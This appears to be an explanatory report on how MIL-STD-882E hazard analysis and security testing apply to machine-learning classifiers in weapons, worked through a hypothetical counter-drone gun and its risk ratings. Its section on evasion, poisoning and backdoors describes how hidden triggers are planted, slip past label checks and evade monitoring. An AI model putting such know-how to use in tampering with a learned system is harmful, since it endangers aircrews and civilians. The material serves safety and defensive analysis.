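# Joint safety and security hazard analysis for machine learning in weapon systems

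## Weapon system safety, security testing and learned components

System safety is the branch of engineering that tries to prevent machines from accidentally killing or injuring people or damaging property. US weapon programs practise it under MIL-STD-882E, a military standard that sets out a common procedure for finding hazards, rating them, and removing them or reducing their risk. Security testing is a separate field, in which testers act as the opponent and look for ways to make a system fail. The two fields now overlap in weapons that contain machine learning, software whose behaviour comes from training on data. An opponent who can make such software give a wrong answer can cause the same shoot-down or missed threat as an ordinary error.

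### What a safety engineer does

Safety engineers assess a machine's risk, which combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, rather than classifying the machine as safe or unsafe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the core of the job as listing every harm the system could do, judging the severity and probability of each, and changing the design until the risk drops below what society will tolerate. It notes that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military use.

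MIL-STD-882E defines the basic terms for this work. A *hazard* is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A *mishap* is an event or series of events resulting in unintentional death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. A *causal factor* is a mechanism that triggers a hazard, such as a worn switch or a coding mistake. The engineer rates each hazard's severity and probability, and a table in the standard converts the two ratings into a risk level.

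System safety also ranks remedies in order of preference. Reed and McEvilley (2018) reproduce the ranking in *Leveraging System Safety to Improve System Security*, a briefing from the Pentagon's research and engineering office. The best remedy is a design without the hazard. Next are design changes that reduce the severity or probability, then devices that interrupt the chain of events, then warnings, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective gear. On a gun, a mechanical stop that keeps the barrel from swinging across the crew's hatch ranks well above a placard telling the crew to keep the hatch shut.

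Much of a weapon safety team's work is paperwork and meetings. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), a talk that a Navy safety engineer gave in a personal capacity, lists the team's duties. The team manages the hazard-tracking system, chairs the system safety working group, sits on the board that controls design changes, monitors the contractor's safety program, approves risk assessments and takes the weapon through a safety review board. The safety engineer, who runs the program's MIL-STD-882E hazard analysis, therefore works inside the program, and Green wants that person involved as early as possible.

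### What a security tester does

The security tester, who looks for and rates ways an opponent could make the system fail, more often comes from outside. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) describe how such an assessment should ideally run in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory.

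The team first settles the goal, the rules of engagement and the threat model (what the supposed opponent knows and can reach). It collects documents, interviews developers if it can, and searches public sources. Then it maps the points where someone could influence the learned part of the system, mostly along the path that data takes. The team looks for weaknesses at those points, plans and carries out attacks, and records their downstream effects. Finally, it works out how the attacks would affect the system's purpose and writes a report with recommended fixes. Smith and colleagues want the team to be independent of the developers so that its members can report bad findings without fearing for their careers or working relationships. They also note that testers typically get the documentation and the finished system, but would learn far more from seeing the development steps.

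Security testers look for some losses that safety engineers would not record. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, covers the confidentiality of a model and its training data as well as the availability and integrity of its output. For example, an opponent who reconstructs secret training images by querying a model has attacked it successfully without injuring anyone.

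### Why the two professions are separate

The age of the safety standard is probably part of the explanation. Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 › Historical Revision Information* dates the first edition to 15 July 1969. That edition had 22 pages, and the current one, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), has 106. According to *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), all branches of the armed forces have required the standard in system development since its release. Attacks on networked systems became a widespread concern much later. The 2023 committee of the National Academies places their rapid evolution in the early 2000s, when safety engineering already had three decades of established practice in dealing with accidents. The foreword to an earlier edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), commits the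 department to protecting people from "accidental death, injury, or occupational illness", wording that gives safety engineers no reason to involve security testers.

The two professions also draw on different evidence. According to a briefing by Reed and McEvilley, system safety has a mature method that grew partly out of lessons from past mishaps. Past accidents are a fair guide to future ones, at least for hardware that keeps wearing out in the same way. Past attacks are a poorer guide because, according to the same briefing, good threat data is scarce and an adversary's methods, timing and objectives are inherently uncertain. This is one reason the two professions often rank the same hazard differently.

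The aims of safety engineering and security testing overlap almost entirely. Reed and McEvilley's working definition of security includes the whole definition of safety (freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, damage and so on) and adds the loss of data and the loss of a capability or function. On that definition, every safety hazard is already a security concern. This overlap is hard to see because the two fields keep different records. A safety engineer keeps a running log of hazards, while a security tester delivers a report on weaknesses at the end of an assessment. A weakness in the path between a camera and a fire-control computer can therefore appear in the tester's report but never be entered in the hazard log.

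At least one official has to look at both safety and security failures. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's January 2023 policy on autonomous weapons, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that office oversees have met test standards in realistic conditions. Those conditions include what an adversary might do, as the National Academies' 2023 committee stresses.

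### What the US bodies are called

The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War. Executive Order 14347 of 5 September 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025), allows the new name as a secondary title in correspondence, public communications and other non-statutory documents. The old name remains controlling in statutes until the law changes. On 22 July 2026, the House voted 216 to 212 for a defense bill that would write the new name into law (Freking, *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill*, 2026). In late November, a formal change still required an act of Congress, according to Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026).

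Official documents therefore use both names. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists the main acquisition instruction as "DOWI 5000.02" in April 2026, but still lists the December 2024 instruction on operational testing as "DODI 5000.98".

The department also renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to its announcement, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026). The change followed a presidential order of September 2026 for agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Vincent notes that the new term changes no existing regulation and marks no technical milestone.

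The office of the Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO) is responsible for giving the forces AI tools. In August 2025 the deputy secretary placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The Air Force, rather than the CDAO, publishes the safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, and a Joint System Safety Standards Working Group works on changes to it. *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (Hales, 2023) reviewed the group's progress.

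### Learned components

A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The usual method for recognising images is supervised learning. People collect pictures and label each one with the right answer. A training program then adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, and the finished model applies the same mapping to new pictures. Nobody writes down what makes an aircraft friendly, so when the output is wrong, there may be no faulty line of code to find.

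Training data limit the conditions in which a model is accurate. The 2023 committee of the National Academies warns that a model will be inaccurate in freezing weather if its training pictures include none. Dirt building up on a sensor can slowly degrade the model's performance, and so can an update to the sensor's software. Models cannot reliably detect inputs outside what their training covered, and a disturbance too faint for the human eye can change the label a model assigns.

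Safety engineers have had little official guidance on these problems. Green told a conference in October 2023 that MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on machine learning. The cover letter to a draft successor, written in January 2021, called the existing guidance "woefully lacking" on the subject because software hazard analysis had for years assumed deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input.

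### A counter-drone gun

In a hypothetical example, an army has 200 vehicles, each with a gun for shooting down drones. A camera follows objects in the sky, and the system keeps a running record, called a *track*, of each one. A learned classifier labels every track "hostile drone", "friendly aircraft" or "other". When the label is "hostile drone", the gun prepares to fire, and an operator has a few seconds to veto the shot. All 200 vehicles run the same trained classifier. The tasks are realistic. Green's examples of what military AI does include detecting drones, classifying their type and recommending whether to engage.

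The gun has two main hazards:

- **Wrong target:** the classifier labels a friendly or civil aircraft "hostile drone", and the gun fires on it.
- **Missed drone:** the classifier labels a hostile drone "other", and the drone gets through.

The classifier has no separate label for civil helicopters, so the correct label is "other". It therefore has to group rescue helicopters with large birds while keeping attack drones out of that class. The operator's veto protects only against the wrong-target hazard, because it can stop a shot but doesn't help if the gun never prepares to fire.

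### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

An *evasion attack* changes what a learned component senses in use to make it give a wrong output. The attacker needs access only to the scene in front of the sensor, not to passwords or files. The National Academies' 2023 committee therefore treats an altered environment as a way around the ordinary points of entry, and warns that camouflage and deception can work even against a system with strong cyber defences. The committee's best-known example is a stop sign that a classifier read as a speed limit sign. The effect lasts only while the change is in view, and the attack does not alter the trained model. For the gun, evasion is most relevant to the missed-drone hazard, because an opponent controls the appearance of its own drones but not of other parties' helicopters.

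*Poisoning* happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with training data or labels so that the trained component misbehaves. The attacker must reach the data before the component is first trained or before it is retrained. Smith and colleagues and the National Academies' committee both flag public datasets as one route. Every vehicle that runs the model then has the fault until someone retrains the model on clean data. If the poisoning makes the classifier worse overall, a program can detect it by testing on images kept out of training, provided the attacker has not reached those too.

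A *backdoor* is harder to detect because it is a hidden behaviour, planted through poisoning or tampering, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker needs access to the training data or the stored model file to plant it, and later needs to put the trigger in front of the camera in the field. The committee describes backdoors that leave every training label correct, so checking the labels does not reveal them. The classifier can pass its tests when the trigger is absent, and the committee calls testing against all possible triggers intractable. It recommends making backdoors difficult to plant and, where the attack would degrade overall performance, monitoring the component while it runs. Monitoring average performance would be unlikely to reveal a backdoor that acts only rarely, such as one that mislabels a single helicopter.

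Opponents may be more likely to exploit flawed software, insiders and open networks than to use these attacks. The committee judges that such traditional threats frequently dominate the new ones. Smith and colleagues point out that someone who can edit a settings file could change the threshold at which a system acts. On the gun, that change could do as much damage as a backdoor.

### The same error on an opponent's schedule

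Fog, a gap in the training data or an opponent can each change the label the gun receives from "friendly aircraft" to "hostile drone", and the gun prepares to fire in the same way whatever the cause. The committee therefore defined "AI corruption" to cover both deliberate and unintentional causes, including cyberattack and heavy rain. Green similarly combines them in a list of causal factors borrowed from Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School. The list includes corrupted training data, regardless of who or what corrupted it, and puts adversarial attacks directly after operator error.

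For a safety engineer, the most important difference between random errors and an attack is that the opponent chooses when the attack happens. Suppose that, without an attack, the classifier mislabels one hostile drone in every 1,000 as "other", and that its errors are independent (the figures are invented). In a raid of 40 drones the expected number of misses is 0.04, so the classifier would miss a drone in about one raid in 25. An opponent with a working evasion attack can alter all 40 drones in the same way on the same night, against any of the 200 vehicles. The opponent can also hold the attack back through every test and exercise, and until they use it the gun's recorded miss rate would still be one in 1,000.

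## How MIL-STD-882E rates a hazard

Rating a hazard's severity and probability is one step in MIL-STD-882E's longer process for managing hazards. Most of the standard's current wording comes from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which Change 1 amended in September 2023 to cover civilian harm.

If a contract invokes the standard without naming any tasks, only the definitions and section 4 are mandatory. The optional parts are two appendices of guidance and 25 tasks, such as a preliminary hazard list or a safety assessment report. A task applies only if the contract names it.

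Pentagon policy applies MIL-STD-882E to weapons like the counter-drone gun. DeLuca and Vega (2024) list the relevant documents in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, a briefing from the Pentagon's research and engineering office. Instruction 5000.88 requires a program's lead systems engineer to use the standard's method. Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs with suitable system safety, protection against tampering, and cybersecurity.

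### The eight elements

The mandatory process has eight elements. Teams usually take them in this order and go back when they need to:

1. The program manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards, which outside requirements apply and how officials will accept risk. They also set up the hazard tracking system, which holds a record for every hazard.
2. They look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the interfaces (including those with people) and the intended use, over the system's whole life.
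3. They assess the risk of each hazard from its severity and probability.
4. They list possible mitigations and estimate how far each would reduce the risk.
5. They choose mitigations and build them in, weighing cost, feasibility and effectiveness.
6. They check by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection that the mitigations are in place and work.
7. The appropriate official accepts the remaining risk before the program exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. A representative of the users must formally concur if the risk is Serious or High.
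8. After the system enters service, the program office keeps the records up to date as the software, the users, the missions and the mishap data change.

For the second element, the Department of Defense tells teams to use mishap data, health data, users' physical characteristics and skills, and lessons from similar systems. The list doesn't include intelligence on how an opponent might attack, so an engineer could follow it without ever speaking to a security tester.

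A hazard's record can hold several risk ratings. The *initial risk* is the first assessment and stays fixed as a baseline. The *target risk* is the level the program manager plans to reach with mitigations. An *event risk* applies to one configuration during one event, such as a field trial or the first delivery to troops. The gun could have a lower event risk for a trial on a closed range, where no helicopters fly, than for its first deployment near a city.

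### Severity

MIL-STD-882E has four severity categories, and a mishap falls into a category if it could meet any one of that category's criteria.

| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put three or more people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
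| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness costing at least one work day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness costing no work days | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

The gun's wrong-target hazard is Catastrophic (category 1), the highest severity category, because the shot could kill the aircraft's crew. Shooting down a helicopter with one pilot and shooting down an airliner with 200 passengers both fall into category 1, so the category alone doesn't show that the second mishap would be far worse.

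### Probability

Each probability level has two verbal descriptions, one for a single item and one for a fleet. Table A-II in Appendix A adds example numbers.

| Level | One item, over its life | Whole fleet | Example number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to happen often | Happens continuously | 1 in 10 or more |
| B Probable | Will happen several times | Will happen frequently | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 |
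| C Occasional | Likely to happen at some time | Will happen several times | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 |
| D Remote | Unlikely but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 1 in a million to under 1 in 1,000 |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it won't happen | Unlikely but possible | Under 1 in a million |
| F Eliminated | Cannot happen | Cannot happen | None |

The numerical definitions are guidance. The mandatory table, Table II, gives only verbal descriptions, with a note that Improbable generally means less than one in a million. The Department of Defense generally prefers representative data on how often a hazard occurs and accepts the verbal descriptions where no such data exist. A program must document any numerical definitions it uses.

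Level F is only for hazards that are no longer present. Training, warnings, doctrine and protective equipment cannot move a hazard to F, however well they work.

An engineer who uses the numbers has to choose an exposure, the amount of use over which to count mishaps. Appendix A allows several, including the life of one item, flight hours, missile firings, miles driven and years of service. The upper rows of the table make little sense if the exposure is a lifetime. A mishap with a 1 in 20 chance of happening during an item's life falls in the numerical range for Probable, but it won't happen "several times" in that life. Those rows fit better with a shorter exposure, such as a year or a mission.

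### The matrix, and the gun with no attacker

The engineer joins the two grades into a *risk assessment code*, such as 1D, and looks up the risk level in the matrix:

| Probability | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Marginal | 4 Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
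| D Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Eliminated hazards get no risk level. A program may use different definitions or a different matrix only if it derives them from the standard's tables and its service formally approves them.

Suppose that each gun, over its life, tracks 1,000 friendly or civil aircraft. The classifier labels one in 100,000 of them "hostile drone", and the operator fails to veto one in 20 of the resulting shots. Suppose also that every shot brings the aircraft down. (All of these figures are invented.) The expected number of mishaps per vehicle is then:

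1,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/20 = 0.0005

That is a lifetime chance of 5 in 10,000, which falls in the Remote range. The severity is Catastrophic, so the code is 1D and the risk is Serious.

The chance is near the top of the Remote range. If the classifier made twice as many errors, the chance would rise to 1 in 1,000, which counts as Occasional, and the risk would be High. Lowering the risk to Medium is much harder, because the chance would have to fall by a factor of more than 500 to become Improbable. Remote covers three powers of ten, while Probable and Occasional cover one each.

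The choice of exposure can also change the risk level for the same gun. The 1D rating applies to one vehicle over its life. Per aircraft tracked, the chance of a mishap is 5 in 10 million, which is Improbable, and the risk becomes Medium. Over the lives of all 200 vehicles, the expected number of mishaps is 0.1, and the risk becomes High. The engineer must document the numerical definitions, so a reviewer can at least see which exposure was used.

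No reduction in probability, short of eliminating the hazard, takes a Catastrophic hazard below Medium. Low appears only in the Negligible column.

### The order of preference for mitigations

Where a program cannot eliminate a hazard, the Department of Defense tells it to reduce the risk to the lowest acceptable level that cost, schedule and performance allow. For the gun, the five types of mitigation, from most to least effective, might look like this:

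1. **Choose a design without the hazard.** The army could replace the gun with a radio jammer, which cannot shoot anyone down (though it would bring hazards of its own).
2. **Alter the design to reduce severity or probability.** The gun could use ammunition that destroys itself below the height at which most helicopters fly.
3. **Add engineered features or devices.** An interlock could block the gun whenever the target transmits a friendly identification signal.
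4. **Add warning devices.** An alarm could tell the operator that a target marked "hostile drone" is as large as a crewed aircraft.
5. **Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.** The army could train operators to recognise helicopters and tell them in advance about rescue flights.

Programs should avoid relying on the fifth type alone for a Catastrophic or Critical hazard. The operator's veto doesn't fit clearly into one type. The switch is an engineered device, but it protects the helicopter only if a person recognises the aircraft within a few seconds, which depends on training. In the invented figures, removing the veto would raise the expected number of mishaps twentyfold to 1 in 100 per vehicle, and the risk would be High.

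A mitigation may make a hazard much less likely without changing its rating. If the identification interlock stopped nine out of ten wrong shots, the lifetime chance would fall from 5 in 10,000 to 5 in 100,000. The probability level would still be Remote, so the code would stay 1D and the risk Serious. An official who looked only at the code would not see the improvement, although the tracking system would contain the evidence for it.

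### Why software has a separate route

Section 4.4 of the standard tells engineers not to rely on severity and probability alone when they assess software. The Department of Defense explains that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. It adds that most software is specific to one application, so engineers cannot estimate its reliability as they would for hardware.

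An engineer can run a thousand identical hardware switches until they wear out and use the results to predict when the next thousand will fail. Code doesn't wear out, and a conventional program with a mistake in it fails every time it receives the input that exposes the mistake. Its failure rate therefore depends on how often that input occurs, so failure records from another system with different inputs are a poor guide.

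The classifier's error rate of one in 100,000 is the kind of number that section 4.4 warns about. A learned component is easier to measure than most code in one respect, since testers can show it labelled pictures and count the mistakes. But to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, they would need it to classify about 300,000 independent pictures without an error. Even then, the result would hold only for conditions like those in the test.

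The standard has a second method for assessing software. Engineers assign each function a *software control category*, which reflects how much authority it has over dangerous hardware and what else could stop a mishap. They combine the category with the severity of the mishap to get a *software criticality index*, which sets the *level of rigor*, meaning how much analysis and testing the function needs. The index does not measure risk, so a function with the most demanding index may be acceptable once the team has done that work. The team's findings then feed into the risk assessment for the whole system.

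### Change 1 and civilian harm

The Pentagon issued Change 1 on 27 September 2023 to carry out one item in its August 2022 action plan on civilian harm. The item called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features that protect civilians, such as ways to make a weapon safe, abort an attack after launch or adjust the size of an explosion.

The amendment was modest. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) quotes the main changes. The foreword now includes "mitigating risk of civilian harm" among the department's commitments and adds planners who work on civilian harm to the professions that should use the standard. The amendment also defines civilian harm and adds requirements on it to the examples of outside requirements that a program must identify under the first element and put into its specifications. The remaining edits updated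 references, made the general requirements contractually binding and tidied the text.

The three features named in the action plan do not appear in the passages that Hales quotes. The list of changes includes no changes to the severity categories, the probability levels or the matrix, so the gun's wrong-target hazard is still rated 1D under Change 1.

Civilian harm is death or injury of civilians, or damage to civilian objects that are not lawful military targets, caused by military operations during hostilities. Where practicable, programs also consider wider effects on the services and systems that civilians depend on. If the gun shot down a civil rescue helicopter during a battle, that would be civilian harm. If it shot down a friendly army helicopter and hurt no civilians, the severity category would be the same, but it would not be civilian harm. Unlike the definition of a mishap, the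 definition of civilian harm does not include the word "unintentional".

### The unfinished revision

The last full revision of the standard dates from May 2012. In February 2021, defense standards officials decided to set up the Joint System Safety Standards Working Group, which first met that October.

The group first looked for a replacement, because US law requires federal agencies to use standards from outside government when that is lawful and practical. According to Hales, it identified 31 candidates and drew up ten essential criteria. Only one candidate, GEIA-STD-0010 Rev A from the engineering body SAE International, was worth a full evaluation. The group rejected it in December 2022 because it had no mandatory risk matrix, did not require officials to approve a risk before people were exposed to it, had too little on tracking hazards, and had to be bought.

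None of the ten criteria concerned machine learning or deliberate attack. The word "cyber" appeared once, in a list of the kinds of system a standard had to cover, along with land, sea, air and space.

In March 2023 the council that oversees defense standards also directed the group to formally ask standards bodies whether they could supply a suitable document, and to list the gaps in MIL-STD-882E. The group started the gap analysis on 31 May 2023 and expected to need two or three months to rank the findings.

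It took much longer. An October 2024 status briefing, *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), listed 62 gaps, each with a priority and an outline of a fix. The group had scheduled six meetings between August and October 2024 for its voting members to discuss the gaps, but it had not yet sent its request to the standards bodies. It could still recommend adopting an outside standard, cancelling MIL-STD-882E or revising it. If it chose revision and the council agreed, the Air Force would prepare revision F in increments and then decide what to put in revision G.

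DeLuca and Vega gave the number of gaps but did not list them, so the briefing does not show whether machine learning or cyberattack is among them. Machine learning seems more likely, because the group's organisation chart includes the Pentagon's chief AI office but no cybersecurity office. The chart also includes specialists in software, weapon safety and human factors.

The Pentagon was also preparing guidance on machine learning outside the standard. In July 2024, *Specialty Engineering Overview* (DeLuca, 2024) listed a handbook on system safety engineering for machine learning, planned for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and two Defense Acquisition University courses on AI system safety. A handbook can reach engineers sooner than a revised standard, but a contractor has to follow it only if a contract or policy requires it.

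Revision F has not replaced MIL-STD-882E. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec lists the Air Force document of September 2023 as active and the most current. On 1 May 2026, the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued a supplement to Air Force safety rules that still refers to MIL-STD-882E for its definition of High risk.

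## Whether harm caused by an attacker counts as a mishap

Under MIL-STD-882E, a program has to record a condition as a hazard and get an official to accept its risk only if it could lead to a mishap. The definition of a mishap therefore determines which of an opponent's actions the safety engineer has to analyse. Two words matter most in the Department of Defense's 2012 definitions, under which a hazard could lead to an "unplanned" event and a mishap results in "unintentional" death, injury, damage or other listed harm. Hales lists no change to either definition in Change 1.

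Neither definition specifies whose plan or intention counts. Suppose an opponent puts a marking on a friendly helicopter so that the classifier labels it "hostile drone", and the gun shoots it down. The opponent planned the event and intended the deaths, while the gun's designers and crew did neither. On what might be called the *combat-loss reading*, harm that an opponent intends is a combat loss and falls outside the standard. On the *own-side reading*, harm that the weapon's designers and operators did not intend is a mishap, whoever caused it.

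### Why the drafters chose these words

*MIL-STD-882E: Mandatory Definitions* (Rodriguez, 2012), a consultant's presentation given five months after the standard came out, explains that the drafters put "unplanned" into the definition of a hazard to emphasise that mishaps are typically not planned events. They also extended the definition of a mishap to include environmental damage from planned events, so that environmental specialists could use the same method. The slides do not mention attackers, but "typically" would be an odd word for a rule meant to exclude them.

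The environmental extension, which covers harm from planned events, suggests whose plans matter. Such an event might be a live-firing exercise that leaves lead in the soil, and the weapon's own users plan those exercises. If "planned" means planned by the users, "unplanned" most naturally means unplanned by them too, so an enemy attack counts as unplanned. This is weak evidence, since the drafters were thinking about pollution.

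A weapons standard also needs the word "unintentional" to exclude the harm a weapon is meant to cause. The department defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage, and a working gun can cause all three. Without some reference to intention, shooting down a hostile drone would count as a mishap because it destroys property. For this purpose, the definition needs to refer only to the intentions of the side using the weapon, not an attacker's.

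### The case for treating attacks as combat losses

The combat-loss reading depends on three premises, each open to an objection:

1. *A mishap requires unintentional harm.* A critic could say that "unintentional" applies only to "death", the word it precedes, and not to the damage later in the list. This objection is weak, because the foreword also speaks of protecting property from "accidental" destruction or damage.
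2. *Harm that an enemy brings about on purpose is intentional.* It is intentional only from the enemy's side. In a friendly-fire death, the shooter means to fire but does not mean to kill a friend. The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011) nevertheless refers to "friendly fire mishaps" and has safety investigators look into them. That instruction governs accident investigation and not design, so it shows how the department uses the word without settling what the standard means.
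3. *A condition that leads only to intentional harm is not a hazard.* Few weaknesses in a classifier lead only to intentional harm. If an opponent's marking can turn a helicopter into a "hostile drone", a new squadron badge or a patch of glare might do the same. The weakness would then stay in the hazard log even on the combat-loss reading, and only the attacks would drop out of its probability.

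The combat-loss reading fits ordinary speech. When an arsonist burns down a warehouse, people don't call the fire an accident, even though the owner and the architect never wanted it. The Navy and Marine Corps have also excluded combat and hostile losses from their mishap counts. Counting all harm that the weapon's own side did not want as a mishap would raise a practical concern, because every vehicle lost to enemy artillery would then need a hazard record.

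### The case for judging by the operators' intentions

Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) adopt the own-side reading in *Managing Inherent Risk*, which compares military safety standards with those for cars. They interpret a mishap as harm "not intended by the designers and operators", a phrase that does not appear in the standard's definition.

This reading also depends on three premises:

1. *"Unintentional" separates the harm that a weapon's users want from the harm they do not.* The objection is that the word could do this and exclude enemy action as well. "Accidental", the foreword's word, suits a short circuit better than sabotage. The best reply comes from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, so the enemy's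 intentions are irrelevant. The definition applies only within the directive, but the directive requires weapons to follow MIL-STD-882E.
2. *Designers and operators do not want the gun to hit a friendly aircraft.* An operator who has turned traitor might want exactly that. "Operators" therefore has to mean people using the weapon as their commanders authorised, or the reading would exclude the insider attack.
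3. *It does not matter who causes the unwanted harm.* The standard's definition of a causal factor covers any mechanism that triggers a hazard and makes no exception for hostile ones. Here the artillery objection applies, because a shell is also a cause of unwanted harm.

Counting only harm that involves the system itself can answer the artillery objection. The standard requires officials to accept the risk of "system-related hazards". An enemy shell can destroy the gun without any fault in the gun, whereas the shot at the helicopter happens through the gun's own classifier and barrel. System safety already makes a similar distinction for explosives. The Department of Defense lists requirements for insensitive munitions among those a program must identify. These munitions are designed to react less violently when fire, bullets or fragments strike them. Even when an enemy fires the bullet,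 the design affects how violently the ammunition reacts.

Work on self-driving cars supports leaving blame out of the definition. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) propose a definition of loss which notes that allocating blame does not affect whether a loss occurred. In one of their examples, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi struck the pedestrian, stopped, lost track of the person, and then dragged them while pulling over. The robotaxi needed fixing regardless of the other driver's part in the crash.

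With that limit, the own-side reading is stronger. It explains why a weapons standard mentions intention, and it fits the department's treatment of friendly fire. Directive 3000.09 also supports it, because its definition of "failure" includes enemy cyberattacks, supply-chain infiltration, jamming, spoofing and decoys as well as human error and coding mistakes.

### One set of losses for both professions

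Reed and McEvilley avoid the argument over intention by starting from losses. They define a loss as the degradation, removal or destruction of an asset, which may be intangible. They treat every safety loss as a security loss too, but treat damage to or loss of data, information, capability, function or process as a security loss only.

A *loss scenario* then describes how causal factors and conditions combine in a particular system and environment to produce each loss. The causal factors include attack and subversion, error, fault and failure, and abuse and misuse. The conditions include exposures, hazards and vulnerabilities. Analysts can therefore consider both an altered marking and a patch of glare in the same analysis of a wrong shot, without first deciding whether the result would be a mishap.

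Reed and McEvilley's list leaves out intention, so it does not distinguish wanted from unwanted destruction. They note that weapons are intended to cause harm through lethal force, so an engineer using the list still has to exclude the gun's proper targets. Their definitions also do not change what MIL-STD-882E requires.

### Five test cases

The table applies both readings, and Reed and McEvilley's list, to five invented attacks on the gun.

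| Case | Combat-loss reading | Own-side reading | Reed and McEvilley |
|---|---|---|---|
| An altered marking makes the gun fire on a friendly aircraft | Not a mishap | Mishap | Safety and security loss |
| A disguised drone gets through and people die | Not a mishap | Doubtful | Safety and security loss |
| A backdoor fires by chance in a peacetime exercise and the gun hits an aircraft | Probably a mishap | Mishap | Safety and security loss |
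| An attacker damages the gun but hurts nobody | Not a mishap | Mishap, if the damage comes through the gun's own behaviour | Safety and security loss |
| A thief copies the model's weights and nothing breaks | Not a mishap | Not a mishap | Security loss only |

The combat-loss reading is hard to apply to the altered marking. Suppose investigators blame the opponent and then learn that the helicopter's own ground crew had applied the marking as a squadron badge. The same deaths would then count as a mishap. A safety engineer designing the gun years earlier cannot know who will apply the marking, and may need the same fix in both cases.

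The disguised drone is harder to classify. The combat-loss reading excludes the entire missed-drone hazard, with or without a disguise, because whoever sends an attack drone intends the deaths, even when only fog hides the drone. The own-side reading seems to include the hazard, since the gun's designers and operators wanted nobody to die. But the drone killed the people, and might have done so even if the gun had not been there.

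The standard's other definitions support either answer in this case. The Department of Defense calls a function safety-critical if its "failure to operate or incorrect operation" will directly result in a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. A gun that fails to fire could meet that description. However, the department also defines system safety as achieving acceptable risk within the constraints of operational effectiveness, among other constraints. This definition separates effectiveness from safety, which suggests that a gun that misses drones is ineffective but not necessarily unsafe.

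Suppose an opponent planted the backdoor for use in a war, but an air ambulance happens to display the trigger during an exercise and the weapon fires on it. Nobody intended any deaths that day, so the event is probably a mishap even on the reading that treats harm caused by an attacker as a combat loss. A defender of that reading could reply that planting the backdoor already showed an intention to kill, but this would stretch "combat loss" to cover an exercise with no enemy present. If the accidental firing is a mishap, the safety engineer has to deal with the backdoor on either reading.

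The Department of Defense's investigation rules also use the word "mishap" for an event caused by a crime. When safety investigators find criminal activity that is "causal to the mishap", they must suspend their work, preserve the evidence and notify the authority that convened the investigation. That authority decides whether the safety investigation will proceed.

Equipment damage is enough for a mishap. Suppose an attacker shows the camera false targets until the motor that turns the gun burns out, and the repair costs $400,000 (an invented figure). On the own-side reading, this is a mishap of Marginal severity. An attack that only shut the gun down for an hour, without damaging it, would not be a mishap, because the definition covers the loss of equipment but not a temporary loss of its use. Reed and McEvilley would count the shutdown as a loss of capability.

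Theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, is not a mishap under either reading because it causes none of the listed harms. The standard's definition of monetary loss covers repair, replacement, cleanup, injury, liabilities and fines, but not the value of a secret. The theft is a loss under Reed and McEvilley's definition because it destroys the weights' secrecy, which is an intangible asset. The safety engineer still has reason to hear about the theft, since the thief can use the weights to test disguises in private. The two professions rank the same weakness differently partly because they define loss differently.

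### Three categories of risk for defense systems

Braun and colleagues offer a way to handle the missed drone without forcing it into the definition of a mishap. They divide the risks of a defense system into three categories, using a missile system that protects a civilian area from air attack as their example:

1. **Unintended harm caused by the system.** Debris from an interception falls on a house, or a missile launches without a command. Engineers should reduce this risk much as they would for a civilian machine.
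2. **Intended harm caused by the system.** The missile destroys its target. Reducing this risk would defeat the system's purpose, so military decisions and the law of armed conflict govern it.
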